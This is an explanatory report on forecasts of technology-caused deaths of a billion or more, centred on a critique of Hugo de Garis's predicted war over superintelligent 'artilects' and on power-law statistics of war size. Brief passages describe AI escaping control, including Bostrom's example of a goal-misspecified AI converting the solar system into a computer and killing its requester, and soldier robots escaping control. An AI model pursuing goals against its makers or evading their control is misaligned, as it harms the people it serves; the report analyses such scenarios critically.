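# Gigadeath scenarios: arguments that advanced technology will kill billions, and who is expected to do it

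## What is a gigadeath scenario?

A gigadeath scenario is a forecast in which people armed with advanced technology, or the technology itself, kill a billion people or more. The deaths may come from one war, one attack or a linked series of events. Indirect deaths also count, such as starvation if smoke from a nuclear war dimmed the sun and harvests failed. An asteroid or a natural plague would not qualify, because neither people nor technology would have caused the deaths.

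Hugo de Garis, an Australian AI researcher, did the most to popularize the word. He predicted a war late this century over whether to build machines vastly more intelligent than humans. Other writers expect killing on this scale from dictators, nuclear powers, apocalyptic sects, lone individuals or AI systems acting on their own. Part of their disagreement is about human nature and may never end. But much of it is about questions that evidence can help answer: how large wars become, which weapons could reach so many people, and who could obtain them.

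### The scale

The table compares a billion deaths with the worst events of the past century or so. Its shares of world population are based on rough totals of 1.8 billion people in 1914, 2.3 billion in 1940, 6.2 billion in 2001 and 8.3 billion today.

| Event | Deaths | Share of people then alive | Number of such events in a billion deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks of September 11, 2001 | about 3,000 | 1 in 2 million | about 330,000 |
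| First World War | about 20 million | 1 in 90 | 50 |
| Second World War | 50 to 85 million | between 1 in 46 and 1 in 27 | 12 to 20 |
| Gigadeath event today | 1 billion | 1 in 8 | 1 |
| Extinction today | about 8.3 billion | everyone | – |

Estimates of the Second World War's death toll vary widely, partly because they differ on how many deaths from famine and disease to include. The world's population has grown since then, so a war that killed the same share of humanity today would kill roughly 180 to 310 million people. A gigadeath event would kill 12 to 20 times as many people as the Second World War did, and three to six times as large a share of humanity.

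Extinction would kill about eight times as many people as a catastrophe with a billion deaths. That ratio is smaller than the ratio between a billion deaths and the toll of the Second World War, but evidence is scarcest for the step from a billion deaths to extinction.

### A billion deaths and extinction

A catastrophe that killed a billion people today would leave about 7.3 billion, as many as were alive around 2014. One that killed nine people in ten would leave some 830 million, close to the world's population in the second half of the eighteenth century. A war could therefore kill seven billion people, seven times the gigadeath threshold, without bringing the species near extinction in numbers alone, though the survivors might not be able to feed themselves and rebuild.

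In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) defined an existential risk as one that threatens either to annihilate intelligent life that began on Earth or to curtail its potential permanently and drastically. He contrasted such "terminal" disasters with "endurable" ones, from which humanity could eventually recover, such as a world war fought with conventional weapons or a Nazi-style empire that lasted a decade. Endurable disasters like these would still be terminal for many of the individuals and peoples caught in them.

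A gigadeath event and an existential catastrophe can therefore each occur without the other. A nuclear war might kill two billion people but leave survivors who restored industry and science within a few centuries. Bostrom's existential catastrophes include cases in which human life continues but never again develops, and these might involve no mass killing. An engineered plague with no survivors would be both a gigadeath event and an existential catastrophe.

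The two claims also need different proof. Someone predicting a billion deaths must show that an agent could obtain enough of some weapon, deliver it across several countries or continents, and overcome people's efforts to protect themselves. Wars, famines and epidemics that killed tens of millions give at least a starting point for the estimate. Someone predicting extinction must also explain how the killing would reach isolated islands, crews at sea and people with natural resistance to a disease, and why no surviving group would recover. Bostrom acknowledged that most of the gravest existential risks have no precedent to reason from.

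His treatment of nuclear war illustrates the gap. He asked whether an all-out exchange would exterminate humankind and gave no definite answer. He noted that the climatic effects were poorly understood, that future arsenals might exceed those of the Cold War, and that if civilisation collapsed, people living in stone-age conditions might or might not prove hardier than other animals. He argued that this uncertainty is enough to make nuclear war an existential *risk*. That is reasonable for anyone deciding what to guard against, but it is not evidence that extinction would follow. Doubt about extinction also does not rule out a billion deaths, so critics who show that some people would survive a nuclear war have not refuted the gigadeath forecast.

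### From megadeath to gigadeath

The older word "megadeath", meaning a million deaths, came into use in the 1950s as a unit for counting the victims of nuclear war. Writers usually credit it to Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, the American research institute where much early thinking about nuclear war took place. Farsight's *The Eccentric World of Herman Kahn*, for instance, says he invented the unit for his own calculations.

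The credit is doubtful. Kahn's best-known book, *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), gives deaths in millions and has a chart headed "Tragic but Distinguishable Postwar States", but it does not contain the word megadeath. In a 1982 interview, Kahn said that he knew of no analyst who used the term. He said that "the peace people" used it and assumed that the analysts did too. Kahn had an obvious interest in disowning such an ugly word, and his memory cannot settle what every planner said in the 1950s. Still, the prominent early uses that historians cite come from critics. Marcus Raskin published an essay called "The Megadeath Intellectuals" in 1963. In Stanley Kubrick's 1964 film *Dr. Strangelove*, a general who speaks lines close to Kahn's has a folder of targets measured in megadeaths.

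A gigadeath is a thousand megadeaths, or a billion deaths. In a 2007 interview, de Garis defined the term as the number of people a major war late in the twenty-first century would typically kill, extrapolating from deaths in major wars over the previous two centuries. His definition assumes that the death toll of major wars will keep rising. In this report, the term means only a death toll of a billion or more, whether or not the history of war points to one.

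### Soddy's lever and Wells's handbag

The fear that one person might be able to destroy the world is older than either word, and older than the atomic bomb. In Robert Cromie's novel *The Crack of Doom* (1895), the leader of a secret society plans to blow up the planet with the energy locked in matter. The book appeared a year before Henri Becquerel discovered radioactivity. Scientists soon had reasons to discuss the idea too. By 1903 the physicist Ernest Rutherford and the chemist Frederick Soddy, working in Montreal, had established that atoms held more than a million times the energy of any source previously known on Earth, as Thaddeus Trenn recounts in *The Central Role of Energy in Soddy's Holistic and Critical Approach* (1979).

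In a 1904 lecture to the British Army's Royal Engineers, Soddy suggested that all heavy matter might contain a store of energy like radium's, which nature released very slowly. A man who could control that release, he said, would have "a weapon by which he could destroy the earth if he chose". *The Origins of British Nuclear Culture, 1895–1939* (1995) takes the passage from a 1958 biography of Soddy, published after Hiroshima had made him look prophetic, but the idea fits what he was publishing at the time. According to *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986), a history of how scientists and the public received the discovery of fission, Soddy had already described the Earth in 1903 as a storehouse of explosives that perhaps awaited only a suitable detonator.

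In his lecture, Soddy assumed that someone would choose to cause the destruction. Rutherford, joking with a colleague in 1903, imagined a mistake: with the right detonator, a wave of atomic disintegration might pass through all matter, so that "some fool in a laboratory might blow up the universe unawares". He was not worried, and later told a friend that if such a thing were feasible, it would have happened long ago on so old a planet. That is a strong argument that ordinary natural conditions could not set off such an accident, but a weak argument that a device no natural process would ever assemble could not.

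In his 1905 Nobel lecture, Pierre Curie warned that radium could become very dangerous in criminal hands. The injuries he described, as Badash and colleagues make clear, were burns, paralysis and death from exposure, which fall well short of destroying cities. The First World War led Soddy to focus on governments. In 1915 he asked his audience to imagine that war being fought with atomic explosives. Two years later he warned that men who controlled atomic energy could very quickly depopulate any part of the world they chose, or all of it.

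H. G. Wells had by then put the physics into a novel. He told a friend that the idea for *The World Set Free* (1914) came from Soddy. Reviewers noticed Soddy's influence, and Scientific American's *H. G. Wells Envisions Atomic Bomb 30 Years ahead of Time* (1914) traced the bomb to his book *The Interpretation of Radium*. Wells's atomic bombs are black spheres two feet across. An airman lifts one with both hands, bites a celluloid stud to let in the air that starts the reaction, and drops it over the side of the aeroplane. The bomb bores into the ground and erupts for weeks, months or years, giving out half of its remaining energy every seventeen days.

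Later writers remember a more general passage, in which Wells's narrator looks back on a century when the power to destroy kept growing but the ability to escape did not grow at all. By the eve of the war, a handbag could hold enough energy to destroy half a city, and any small band of malcontents could use it. The narrator concludes that this had transformed policing as well as war.

A single pull of Soddy's lever kills everyone, whereas Wells's handbag does local damage, so the total depends on how many people use one. Arguments about gigadeath often shift from one danger to the other. If each bag killed half the people in a city of two million, a billion deaths would take a thousand bags, which would mean a war, a large conspiracy or a long run of imitators. Wells writes of malcontents, but in his novel the aircraft of warring states bomb Berlin and Paris.

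Neither man knew how to build the weapon. Badash and colleagues point out that Soddy recognised that the breakup of one radioactive atom did not cause the next to break up. Only the discovery of nuclear fission at the end of 1938 suggested a practical way round this problem, and building the bomb then took the resources of a great power.

### Agents, tools and accidents

The modern debate depends on distinctions already present in these early warnings. The first is between an agent (the person, group, state or machine that acts) and the tool it uses. Émile Torres (2016), in *Who would destroy the world?*, complained that scholars of existential risk had studied the tools at length but said little about the agents, and offered a thought experiment to show what they were missing.

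Torres argued that an estimate of the danger has to cover both the weapons and the people who could use them, which the essay calls the "agent-tool coupling". The essay compares two worlds. World A has many kinds of weapon that could destroy it, and almost every citizen has access to them. World B has only one such weapon, and a quarter of the population has access to it. Judged by technology alone, world B is safer. But if the people of world A are all peaceable and those of world B are psychopaths, world A is safer.

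The conclusion is right, and it can be written as a sum over every pairing of agent and tool. The risk from each pairing is the chance that the agent gets the tool, multiplied by the chance that the agent then uses it, multiplied by the chance that it works as intended. If any of these chances is zero, the pairing poses no risk. A sect that wants the world to end but has only rifles does not threaten a billion people, while a government with thousands of warheads does, even if its leaders are very unlikely to fire them.

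Good intentions do not prevent accidents, so even the peaceful world is at risk. Torres distinguishes terror, which is catastrophe caused on purpose, from error, which is catastrophe caused by mistake, and calculates the risk from error. If 500 people each had a button that would destroy civilisation, and each had a 1 percent chance of pressing it by accident in any decade, the chance that all 500 would avoid pressing it in a decade would be 0.99^500, or about 0.7 percent. Disaster within the decade would be more than 99 percent likely. With the same odds per person, 69 people would be enough to make it more likely than not.

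The result depends on invented inputs. Nobody has measured a 1 percent rate of slips with doomsday buttons, the calculation assumes that slips are independent, and designers of real weapons add locks and second keys so that one slip does nothing. Even so, the risk grows with the number of people who have a button. If all 8.3 billion people in peaceful world A had one, keeping the risk of an accident below 1 percent a decade would require each person's chance of a slip to stay under about one in 800 billion. Kindness can't make people that reliable, and Torres concedes that moral character seems to have no connection with avoiding errors.

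Some cases fall between terror and error. Nuclear states that keep missiles ready to launch at short notice have chosen to risk accidental war, and Bostrom observed that a state may even gain by deliberately making its control systems unsafe, because its threats then become harder to ignore. He also described an AI system far more intelligent than humans whose makers mistakenly give it the goal of solving a mathematical problem. As that goal requires, it turns all the matter in the solar system into a computer and kills the person who asked.

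The remaining distinction is between states and non-state actors, meaning groups or individuals who use violence without being a government. States have laboratories, money and missiles, but they also have territory and a population to lose, which gives most of their leaders a reason to hold back. A small group or lone attacker may have neither to protect, but starts with far weaker tools. An AI system may be a tool used by a state or a group, or a third kind of actor if it pursues goals that nobody intended.

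Writers who forecast a gigadeath event have named these candidates for the killer:

- governments and dictators, some of whom already command large nuclear arsenals;
- radical groups, especially those whose members believe that the world must be destroyed in order to be saved;
- individuals acting alone, if a sufficiently deadly weapon ever comes within one person's reach;
- AI systems, as weapons or as agents;
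- rival human camps that go to war over whether to build such systems at all, as de Garis predicted.

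## Why did Hugo de Garis expect a war over intelligent machines to kill billions?

De Garis expected people to kill one another over whether to build robots that could rise up against their makers, before the most dangerous ones existed. Speaking to the journalist Bruno Bayley, he rejected the plot of the *Terminator* films, in which humans fight machines, because people would become alarmed before the machines became really smart. The war he predicted therefore depends more on people's fear of advanced AI than on what the AI would do.

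### Life and work

So that readers could judge his credibility, de Garis (2001) included a chapter about his life in *The Artilect War*, a draft of the book he published in 2005. Born in Sydney in 1947, he studied applied mathematics and theoretical physics, left Australia at 23, tutored mathematics in Cambridge and worked in the computer industry in Brussels. At 40 he went back to university for a doctorate in AI. He spent 1992 to 1999 in Japan, trying to build what he called an artificial brain.

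De Garis bred neural networks, which are webs of simple units loosely modelled on brain cells. A program generated a hundred or so networks at random, scored each on some task, copied the best with small random changes, and repeated the cycle hundreds of times. His doctoral networks had 16 artificial neurons, and one of them made a pair of stick legs walk. In 1992 he thought of running this process on reprogrammable chips, which would be far faster, and soon afterwards he announced that he would build a brain of a billion neurons by 2001. In 2001 he was working with nearly 100 million. Ben Goertzel's profile *Hugo de Garis* describes a plan to give a billion neurons to a robot kitten called Robokoneko.

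De Garis later worked in Utah and at two Chinese universities. He retired in 2010 and took up advanced mathematics and physics, posting his lectures on YouTube (Danaylov, 2012, *Hugo de Garis on AI*).

De Garis's engineering work shaped his forecast. He could measure how well an evolved circuit performed but rarely understood how it worked, and he concluded that nobody would be able to predict the behaviour of a brain made from millions of them. His taste for publicity also influenced the forecast. He had campaigned for men's liberation in several countries in the 1980s, and he wrote that this had taught him he could promote a new ideology through the media. By 2001 he belonged to a small film company that hoped to bring the war he predicted to the screen. He admitted portraying its two sides in black and white for dramatic effect.

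### The argument

De Garis made his case at length in the 2001 draft and briefly in a 2008 conference paper, both titled *The Artilect War*. His argument has eight steps.

1. Computers will vastly outstrip the brain. If each atom can store one bit, a handheld device could hold about 10^24 bits. If each bit can flip in a millionth of a billionth of a second, the device could perform roughly 10^40 operations a second. A brain has about 10^11 neurons, each with some 10^4 connections that carry at most 10 bits a second, so it manages about 10^16. De Garis called such a machine an artilect, short for "artificial intellect".
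2. Machines will close the gap with humans over decades and in plain sight, as household robots talk and reason better every year.
3. Companies will not want to stop, because the world economy will depend on these products. Armies will be even less willing. The United States and China will each fear that the other will build smarter weapons.
4. Opinion will split. Cosmists will want to build artilects, as a kind of religion and as the next stage of evolution. Terrans will want to forbid them. Cyborgs will want to become artilects by adding components to their own brains.
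5. Nobody will be able to rule out that artilects might exterminate humanity, as people swat mosquitoes. Terrans will therefore think it right to kill millions of Cosmists to save billions of people.
6. Terrans cannot wait. Once artilects exist, humans will have no chance against them, so the Terrans must make a first strike, an attack launched before the enemy grows too strong.
7. Cosmists will follow this reasoning and arm themselves in advance.
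8. Both sides will have the weapons of the late twenty-first century, and the war will kill billions.

In the first step, de Garis predicts far more computing power than his argument needs, and an error of twenty orders of magnitude there would not undermine the other seven steps. An ordinary computer at room temperature must give off at least 3 × 10^-21 joules for every bit it erases, so erasing 10^40 bits a second would take more than a million times the power humanity now uses. De Garis knew that conventional circuits would explode, and he assumed reversible computing, which erases nothing. He also expected storage of one bit per atom by 2020, and no such product has reached the market. But people could feel threatened by machines that only matched them, and AI systems on ordinary chips already rival experts at many kinds of mental work.

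The second step assumes that machines will improve slowly enough for people to form opposing camps. A reader wrote to de Garis that if they improved fast enough, the question of their hostility would be settled first. De Garis said this objection made him think harder than any other. He called the interval between the first signs of real machine intelligence and its runaway growth the "climbing time". He conceded that if it were shorter than about five years, there would be no artilect war, though artilects and humans might still fight. He guessed that it would last at least ten years, probably much longer, and would not begin before about 2030.

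A long interval also poses a problem for de Garis's prediction, because people adapt. He expected the public to get used to clever machines and ignore the warnings until some disaster shocked them. His war therefore requires progress slow enough for mass movements to form, but alarming enough that people stay afraid even as they get used to the machines.

### From a military conflict to billions of dead

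De Garis added the death toll later. *The 21st. Century Artilect*, an essay he wrote in May 1989 (de Garis, 1990), already described the two camps, though it called the second one "Terras". He foresaw a bitter ideological conflict between them on "a planetary and military scale", but he did not estimate how many people it would kill. He mentioned billions of deaths only in a comparison with the physicists of the 1930s, few of whom had thought hard about nuclear war.

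The essay was also more hopeful. It considered a ban or moratorium on artilects, enforced by a "skeleton world government" that the danger might help create. It also suggested shipping whole populations of Cosmist scientists to a distant planet, where they could build their machines and suffer the consequences. De Garis noted that some politicians might still object, since the artilects could come back.

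By 2001, Hugo de Garis could see no way to avoid the war. In *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?*, de Garis (2001) started from about 200 million people killed for political reasons in the twentieth century, extended the trend to the late twenty-first, and arrived at "gigadeaths". The 2008 paper raised the twentieth-century figure to about 300 million and added a graph showing 1 million dead in the Napoleonic Wars, 20 million in the First World War, 50 to 100 million in the Second, and billions in the predicted artilect war. He extended the trend from those three past wars without working out which weapons would kill whom.

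De Garis also changed his account of how the war begins. In the 2001 draft, a disaster turns the public against smart machines, perhaps a household robot poisoning its owners or soldier robots escaping control. The United Nations tries to ban artilects above a safe level of intelligence. Cosmists go underground or move to countries that refuse the ban, other countries impose embargoes, and in time probably every government turns Terran. Several hundred Cosmists then settle secretly on an asteroid, disguised as a mining company or a religious order, to work on artilects and on a weapon that can threaten the Earth, such as a plague of tiny machines that destroys human brains. When the Terrans find out, each side threatens to annihilate the other.

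In the 2008 version, violence begins with arson at robot factories and the assassination of company chiefs. The Terrans then seize a world government in a coup and begin a purge that they expect to kill millions, and the Cosmists fight back.

These are different kinds of war, and the graph fits neither well. The wars on it were fought mainly by states with mass armies. In the asteroid story, a few hundred people with one extraordinary weapon do most of the killing. Whether they could do that depends on what the weapon can do and whether so small a group could make it, and we can't judge either from the death toll at Waterloo or Stalingrad.

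### The audience votes

At the end of his lectures, de Garis asked his listeners to vote on whether humanity should build artilects despite the risk that they might decide to wipe humanity out. He had expected about 10 percent to say yes. The results were usually close to even, ranging from 60/40 in favor to 60/40 against, and he took this as a sign that the conflict would be especially bitter.

The results can't support that conclusion. People who attend a lecture on building brains are not a representative sample of humanity, and they voted after hearing the case from de Garis, an enthusiast. He also chose the names of the camps, and he acknowledged that they favoured the Cosmists. He did not publish the number of votes, the dates or the places. If 100 people were drawn at random from an evenly divided population, their vote would fall between 40/60 and 60/40 about 96 percent of the time.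 Chance alone would therefore produce the spread he saw if his audiences had been drawn at random, but they were not.

Even a better survey would not have shown whether people who say yes in a lecture hall would kill or die for that answer. Many democracies have been evenly split over abortion or nuclear power without a civil war. De Garis himself observed that most of his listeners were, like him, highly ambivalent, and such people seem unlikely to fight a war of extermination.

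He also did not rely on the even split consistently. In his account of the war, he guessed that a majority would side with the Terrans once the danger felt real, because fear is such a strong emotion. A large Terran majority would leave the Cosmists as fugitives. A war between evenly matched sides looks more like the world wars on his graph, but he thought it less likely.

### Which side was he on?

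For about ten years de Garis presented both cases without choosing, until friends accused him of hypocrisy for asking humanity to make a choice he would not make himself. He then chose Cosmism. He described himself as Cosmist in private but Terran in public, because he was raising the alarm. He wanted people to remember him as the "father of the artificial brain" and was horrified that they might call him the "father of gigadeath". The Nazis had murdered his second wife's mother at Auschwitz, and he wrote that he had lived with the consequences of genocide for years.

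De Garis explained his choice with a story. An alien visits the Earth three billion years ago, when it holds only bacteria, and alters their DNA so that they can never evolve into anything larger, which means there will be no plants, animals or Beethoven. De Garis argued that if this would be a tragedy, so would a human decision never to build artilects, whose achievements people can no more imagine than bacteria could imagine a symphony.

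The comparison leaves out the important fact that a ban on artilects, unlike the alien's act, is not permanent. A later generation could lift the ban if someone found a way to make the machines safe, whereas nobody could reverse the extinction of humanity. Someone who cares only about the eventual glory of artilects therefore has a reason to accept delay.

It is unclear how far he would have gone himself. In the essay he said that losing the human species would be a lesser tragedy than never creating artilects, and he admitted that this sounded monstrous. In the draft from the same year he denied being the kind of fanatic who would calmly sacrifice a billion lives for one artilect. Asked to imagine that his research was certain to kill billions of people, he replied that his cold side would continue the work, that the idea repelled him, and that he would have to live with the dilemma. He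 did not think he needed to stop yet, because he believed that human-level machines were decades away and that useful robots would meanwhile free people from dull and dangerous work.

### Would the Terrans strike first?

De Garis's sixth and seventh steps describe what scholars of international politics call a security dilemma, in which each side arms to protect itself and makes the other less safe. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1978, in what became the standard analysis, that the dilemma is worst when attack has the advantage over defence and when nobody can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. Both conditions hold in de Garis's story, since a weapon that protects an asteroid colony can also depopulate the Earth.

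The most persuasive part of his argument is that the Terrans would face a deadline. They would expect the Cosmists to become invincible with time. Washington and Moscow could deter each other for four decades because neither expected that of its rival. The Terrans could also put little trust in a Cosmist promise to stop short of full artilects, because by the time anyone knew the Cosmists had broken it, the Terrans would already have lost.

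The numbers are less persuasive. Suppose a purge would kill 5 million people and permanently end the danger. Counting only today's 8.3 billion people, it would save more lives than it took if the chance that artilects would otherwise exterminate humanity were above 0.06 percent. De Garis's Terrans reason like this. But if the Cosmists have armed themselves, the purge starts a war. A war that killed a billion people would pass the same test only if the chance of extermination were above 12 percent, and one that killed four billion only if it were above 48 percent. Terrans who also counted the generations that extinction would prevent would accept war at a lower risk of extermination, but they would still have to weigh billions of certain deaths, whereas the fifth step refers only to millions.

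De Garis argued that Terrans would accept no risk at all, but a war would not eliminate the risk. He expected new secret societies of Cosmists to form after each defeat, learn from the last attempt and try again, perhaps through several wars, until they won. A Terran leader who believed his account would be sacrificing billions of people only to delay the Cosmists' victory.

Leaders do start wars they would have avoided had they known the consequences, and Terrans who wrongly thought their enemies unprepared might do so too. In the 2001 draft, the colony makes this mistake more likely by keeping its weapon secret until the Terrans discover what it is for. The first strike is therefore possible, but it depends on a miscalculation, while de Garis presented it as the result of a "relentless" logic.

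### Two camps without two countries

A war that kills a billion people needs organised forces on at least one side. De Garis compared his two camps with capitalism and communism, but governments with armies, borders and nuclear weapons backed each of those ideologies, and the two strongest of those governments never fought each other directly. People would disagree about AI within families, companies and military commands. De Garis recognised that opinion would be "smoothly distributed" between the extremes, but replied that at some point everyone would have to choose a side.

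In the 2001 draft, de Garis describes one way the camps could acquire territory. Some countries might accept a ban while others refused because their prosperity depended on smart machines. Embargoes might follow, and the dispute could grow into a war between states with large arsenals. But de Garis treated this split as a passing stage, and thought further accidents would push even the holdouts into the Terran camp.

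His argument about military competition also does not fit the division between Cosmists and Terrans. He expected governments to shelter Cosmist researchers in weapons laboratories even if most of their citizens were Terran, because no government would dare to fall behind. If the United States and China fought under those conditions, both would be building advanced machines. The war might kill a billion people, but it would be caused by their rivalry and have little to do with opposition to building the machines.

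### Why he ruled out compromise

De Garis insisted that humanity must either build artilects or not build them, yet he also proposed a middle course, which was to continue research for 30 or 40 years and decide when machines threatened to overtake people. The ban in his story is another, because it allows machines below a certain level. A society could also permit some kinds of system and forbid others, or require tests before each increase in ability. He expected Terrans to reject such tests as too dangerous near the human level, where a machine might suddenly surpass its examiners, although he thought such a sudden leap unlikely for about 50 years.

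De Garis expected a ban to fail mainly because fanatics would evade it, and a few hundred might be enough. If someone could build an artilect in a basement, he wrote, democracies would have to spy on their citizens like police states. Later in the same draft, he judged that isolated individuals on Earth were unlikely to be able to get the necessary equipment. A few hundred people would be much easier to find if they needed rare and bulky machinery than if they needed only a basement. The prospects for a ban therefore depend on what it takes to build an artilect, which he did not settle.

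Toward the end of the draft he listed eight ways humanity might avoid catastrophe and invited readers to send him more. The Terrans might win quickly, Cosmism might die out, or everyone might become a Cyborg. In the other five, the artilects leave Earth in peace, the Cosmists perish in space, or their artilects leave the solar system, die out or fall victim to still greater artilects. None of the eight has governments agreeing on a limit and enforcing it for good. He found two of them fairly believable. In one, the artilects ignore humans and leave the planet, but he dismissed this because Terran leaders would never accept the risk. In the other, the Cosmists escape into space and build artilects that then leave, but he dismissed this because Terran missiles would catch the fugitives. Both objections are guesses about behaviour and engineering, and they do not justify his claim in the opening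 chapter that a major war was "almost certain".

The roboticist Hans Moravec had already suggested a separation in space. On 28 August 1997 the programmer Hal Finney posted a summary of a Wired interview with de Garis to the Extropians list, an email forum for people who hoped to overcome human limits through technology. In this post, *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans*, Finney (1997) compared de Garis with Moravec, who also imagined advanced AI moving into space while traditional humans kept the Earth. Moravec expected a period of stability in which the machines left the Earth alone while their skills matured, whereas de Garis expected the Terrans to pursue the colonists and try to destroy them. Their technical expectations were similar, but they disagreed about whether people on Earth would tolerate a distant colony. De Garis replied through his Terrans, who argue that distance offers no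 safety from machines able to travel back.

De Garis was then working on a "milli-brain" of a million neurons, and Finney remarked dryly that he had "a ways to go before his machines take over". That was fair about the hardware, but Finney didn't address whether other people's machines might frighten the public.

### The Cyborgs

Many readers told de Garis that people would avoid the conflict by merging with the machines. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, the best-known defender of this view, debated him in the BBC programme *Human V2.0*. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil argued that people would gradually add machine intelligence to their own brains, so the machines would be an extension of humanity rather than a rival species.

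De Garis called this naive because it would work only if everyone changed at the same rate. Rich countries would move first, and millions of people would refuse. He asked readers to picture a mother who adds a speck of advanced circuitry, no bigger than a grain of sugar, to her newborn's brain. The speck would do trillions of times more computing than the brain, so nearly all of the child's thoughts would be alien to her. In his view, she would in effect have killed her baby. Since such people would look normal, Terrans would become more suspicious of everyone.

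The example assumes an enormous change in a single step. Early implants might only restore a lost sense or slightly improve memory, and de Garis conceded that for a time the human and artificial parts of a Cyborg might contribute about equally. Many Terrans would then have a colleague, parent or child with implants, and would find it harder to treat all Cyborgs as enemies. Differences between rich and poor could still cause hatred, but the division would not be the one between Terrans and Cyborgs.

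De Garis thought that millions, if not billions, of people would try enhancement and become Cyborgs. A purge that killed a billion of them would be a gigadeath event even if nobody fought back. But a billion Cyborgs could defend themselves and would have friends in every government, so a purge would be far harder than the quick strike that the 2008 Terrans have in mind.

### Ridicule and the charge of religion

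Some AI researchers dismissed the whole subject. In *Why robots won't rule the world*, the roboticist Chris Malcolm (2000) called the idea that machines would supersede humans "silly" and was surprised that so many well-educated people took it seriously. Knowledge (XXG)'s *Hugo de Garis*, a copy of an older Wikipedia article, quotes Malcolm as calling such scenarios "entertaining science fiction horror stories" that happened to attract the media. If machines never come close to human ability, the second step of de Garis's argument fails, and so does the rest. But Malcolm was arguing against a machine takeover, and de Garis's war could happen without one, so long as enough armed people believed that machines could take over.

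The same article lists Kevin Warwick, a professor of cybernetics at the University of Reading, as a critic because he called the scenario a "hellish nightmare" like those in films. His remark shows distaste for the war but gives no reason to think it improbable, and Warwick took the danger from machines seriously. University of Illinois Press, which published his book *March of the Machines* (2004), says it takes the threat out of fiction and into the real world. His former colleague Mark Bishop recalls that in 1997 Warwick predicted machines would outstrip humans, a prediction similar to one Stephen Hawking made later. Warwick also had a chip implanted in his arm in 1998, which would place him closest to the Cyborgs.

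Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, made a deeper criticism in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), interpreting the forecast as a religious apocalypse. Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writings typically divide the world into two hostile sides, treat present life as wretched, and look forward to a new world where transformed beings live in better bodies. De Garis's forecast has all of these features. He called human lives of 80 years "puny", expected artilects to be immortal, and described Cosmism as a religion for scientists.

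De Garis would have accepted much of the description, and it does not refute him. People have fought wars over religion, and his argument requires Cosmists with religious conviction. The comparison explains how he gets from a range of opinions to two armies, because in an apocalypse everyone must finally take a side. His own audiences had not taken sides even after hearing his lecture, and were both awed by artilects and afraid of them.

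## Do past wars point to a war with a billion dead?

De Garis's only statistical evidence for a death toll in the billions was a graph of three past wars, in which deaths rise from 1 million in the Napoleonic Wars to 20 million in the First World War and 50 to 100 million in the Second. He expected any major war late in this century to kill billions, so this part of his forecast does not depend on artilects. If he was right, a war over Taiwan or Kashmir could also kill billions by then.

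### Redrawing the graph

De Garis's conclusion follows from his numbers, though he gave no formula. A simple one assumes that the death toll of major wars multiplies by the same factor every decade. Fitted on a logarithmic scale to his three wars at the dates they ended, with 75 million deaths for the Second World War, it gives a toll that rises tenfold every 72 years and reaches 6.4 billion in 2090.

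However, his figure for the Napoleonic Wars is low. Estimates that include civilians commonly fall between 3 and 7 million. A higher starting point flattens the line, and because the forecast extends 145 years past the last of the three wars, a small change in the slope changes the forecast greatly.

| Deaths in the Napoleonic Wars | Forecast for 2090 if the Second World War killed 50 million | Forecast for 2090 if it killed 100 million |
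|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 3.6 billion | 9.7 billion |
| 5 million | 450 million | 1.2 billion |

The four forecasts differ by a factor of more than twenty, although all are based on the same three wars. They range from fewer than 500 million deaths to nearly the entire world population that the United Nations projects for that time.

The choice of wars is a worse problem than the numbers. De Garis plotted only famous wars that were each far deadlier than the one before. Choosing wars this way produces a rising line even if wars in general are not getting deadlier, just as writing down only each new highest score from a series of dice throws would.

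He also left out the Taiping Rebellion, a civil war in China from 1850 to 1864 that killed 20 to 30 million people by most estimates. That is at least as many as his figure for the First World War, which was fought half a century later with far more advanced weapons. Most of the rebellion's victims died of hunger and disease. Adding it at 20 million deaths lowers the 2090 forecast from 6.4 billion to 4.9 billion, or to about 720 million if the higher Napoleonic toll is also used.

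De Garis's graph includes nothing after 1945. On the line fitted to his figures, a major war in 2026 would kill about 820 million people. In 2025 the world's deadliest war, between Russia and Ukraine, killed at least 94,700 people, and all organised violence killed about 244,600, according to Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026). De Garis could reply that no war since 1945 was a world war, but then his forecast depends on how often world wars happen, which his graph doesn't show.

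### Richardson's law

Lewis Fry Richardson (1881–1953), a British meteorologist and Quaker, studied how often wars of each size occur. He claimed that wars between states break out at random, with about the same probability every year, and that their sizes follow a power law. In a power law, very large events are rare but far more common than in a bell curve.

Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, illustrates the difference with people's heights. If Americans kept their average height of about 1.7 metres but their heights followed a power law, 180 million of them would be 17 centimetres tall and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Anyone measuring them in random order would find long runs of tiny people and then suddenly a giant. Similarly, decades of small wars reveal little about how large the next one could be.

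The probability that a war kills x people is proportional to x^-α for all sizes above some minimum. Among wars above that minimum, the proportion that kill at least x people is (x / minimum)^-(α − 1). Very large wars are more common when the exponent α is smaller.

Aaron Clauset, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado, tested both of Richardson's claims in 2018. He used 95 wars between states that began from 1823 to 2003, from the Correlates of War project's standard list. They ranged from 1,000 battle deaths, the minimum for inclusion, to 16,634,907 in the Second World War. A power law with an exponent of 1.53 described the 51 wars that had at least 7,061 battle deaths. Clauset generated artificial sets of wars from that law, and 78 percent of them fit it less well than the real wars did. Richardson's claim about the timing of wars also passed its test, but with a lower figure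 of 13 percent.

With this exponent, a war ten times as large is only 3.4 times as rare. Clauset calculated that, if the pattern continues, any given century has a 43 percent chance of a war with at least as many battle deaths as the Second World War.

The same law gives a figure for a billion battle deaths, in two steps:

1. A billion is about 142,000 times the minimum of 7,061. Raised to the power −0.53, that gives 0.0019, so about one in 540 of these larger wars would kill a billion combatants or more.
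2. There were 51 such wars in 181 years, or about 28 per century. Multiplying 28 by 0.0019 gives about 0.05, or a 5 percent chance per century.

At that rate, the median wait would be about 1,320 years. Nautilus, which interviewed Clauset in 2018, reported that his own calculation, which allows for uncertainty in the fit, gave a median of 1,339 years. It also reported a range from under 400 years to 11,000. The range seems to reflect uncertainty about the rate, because a war that arrived at random with a median wait of 1,339 years would have a 19 percent chance of arriving within 400 years, not the 5 percent the magazine reported.

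Much of the uncertainty comes from the exponent, whose standard error is 0.07. Moving it by that amount in either direction changes the estimated chance of a billion battle deaths from 5 percent per century to 2 percent or 11 percent.

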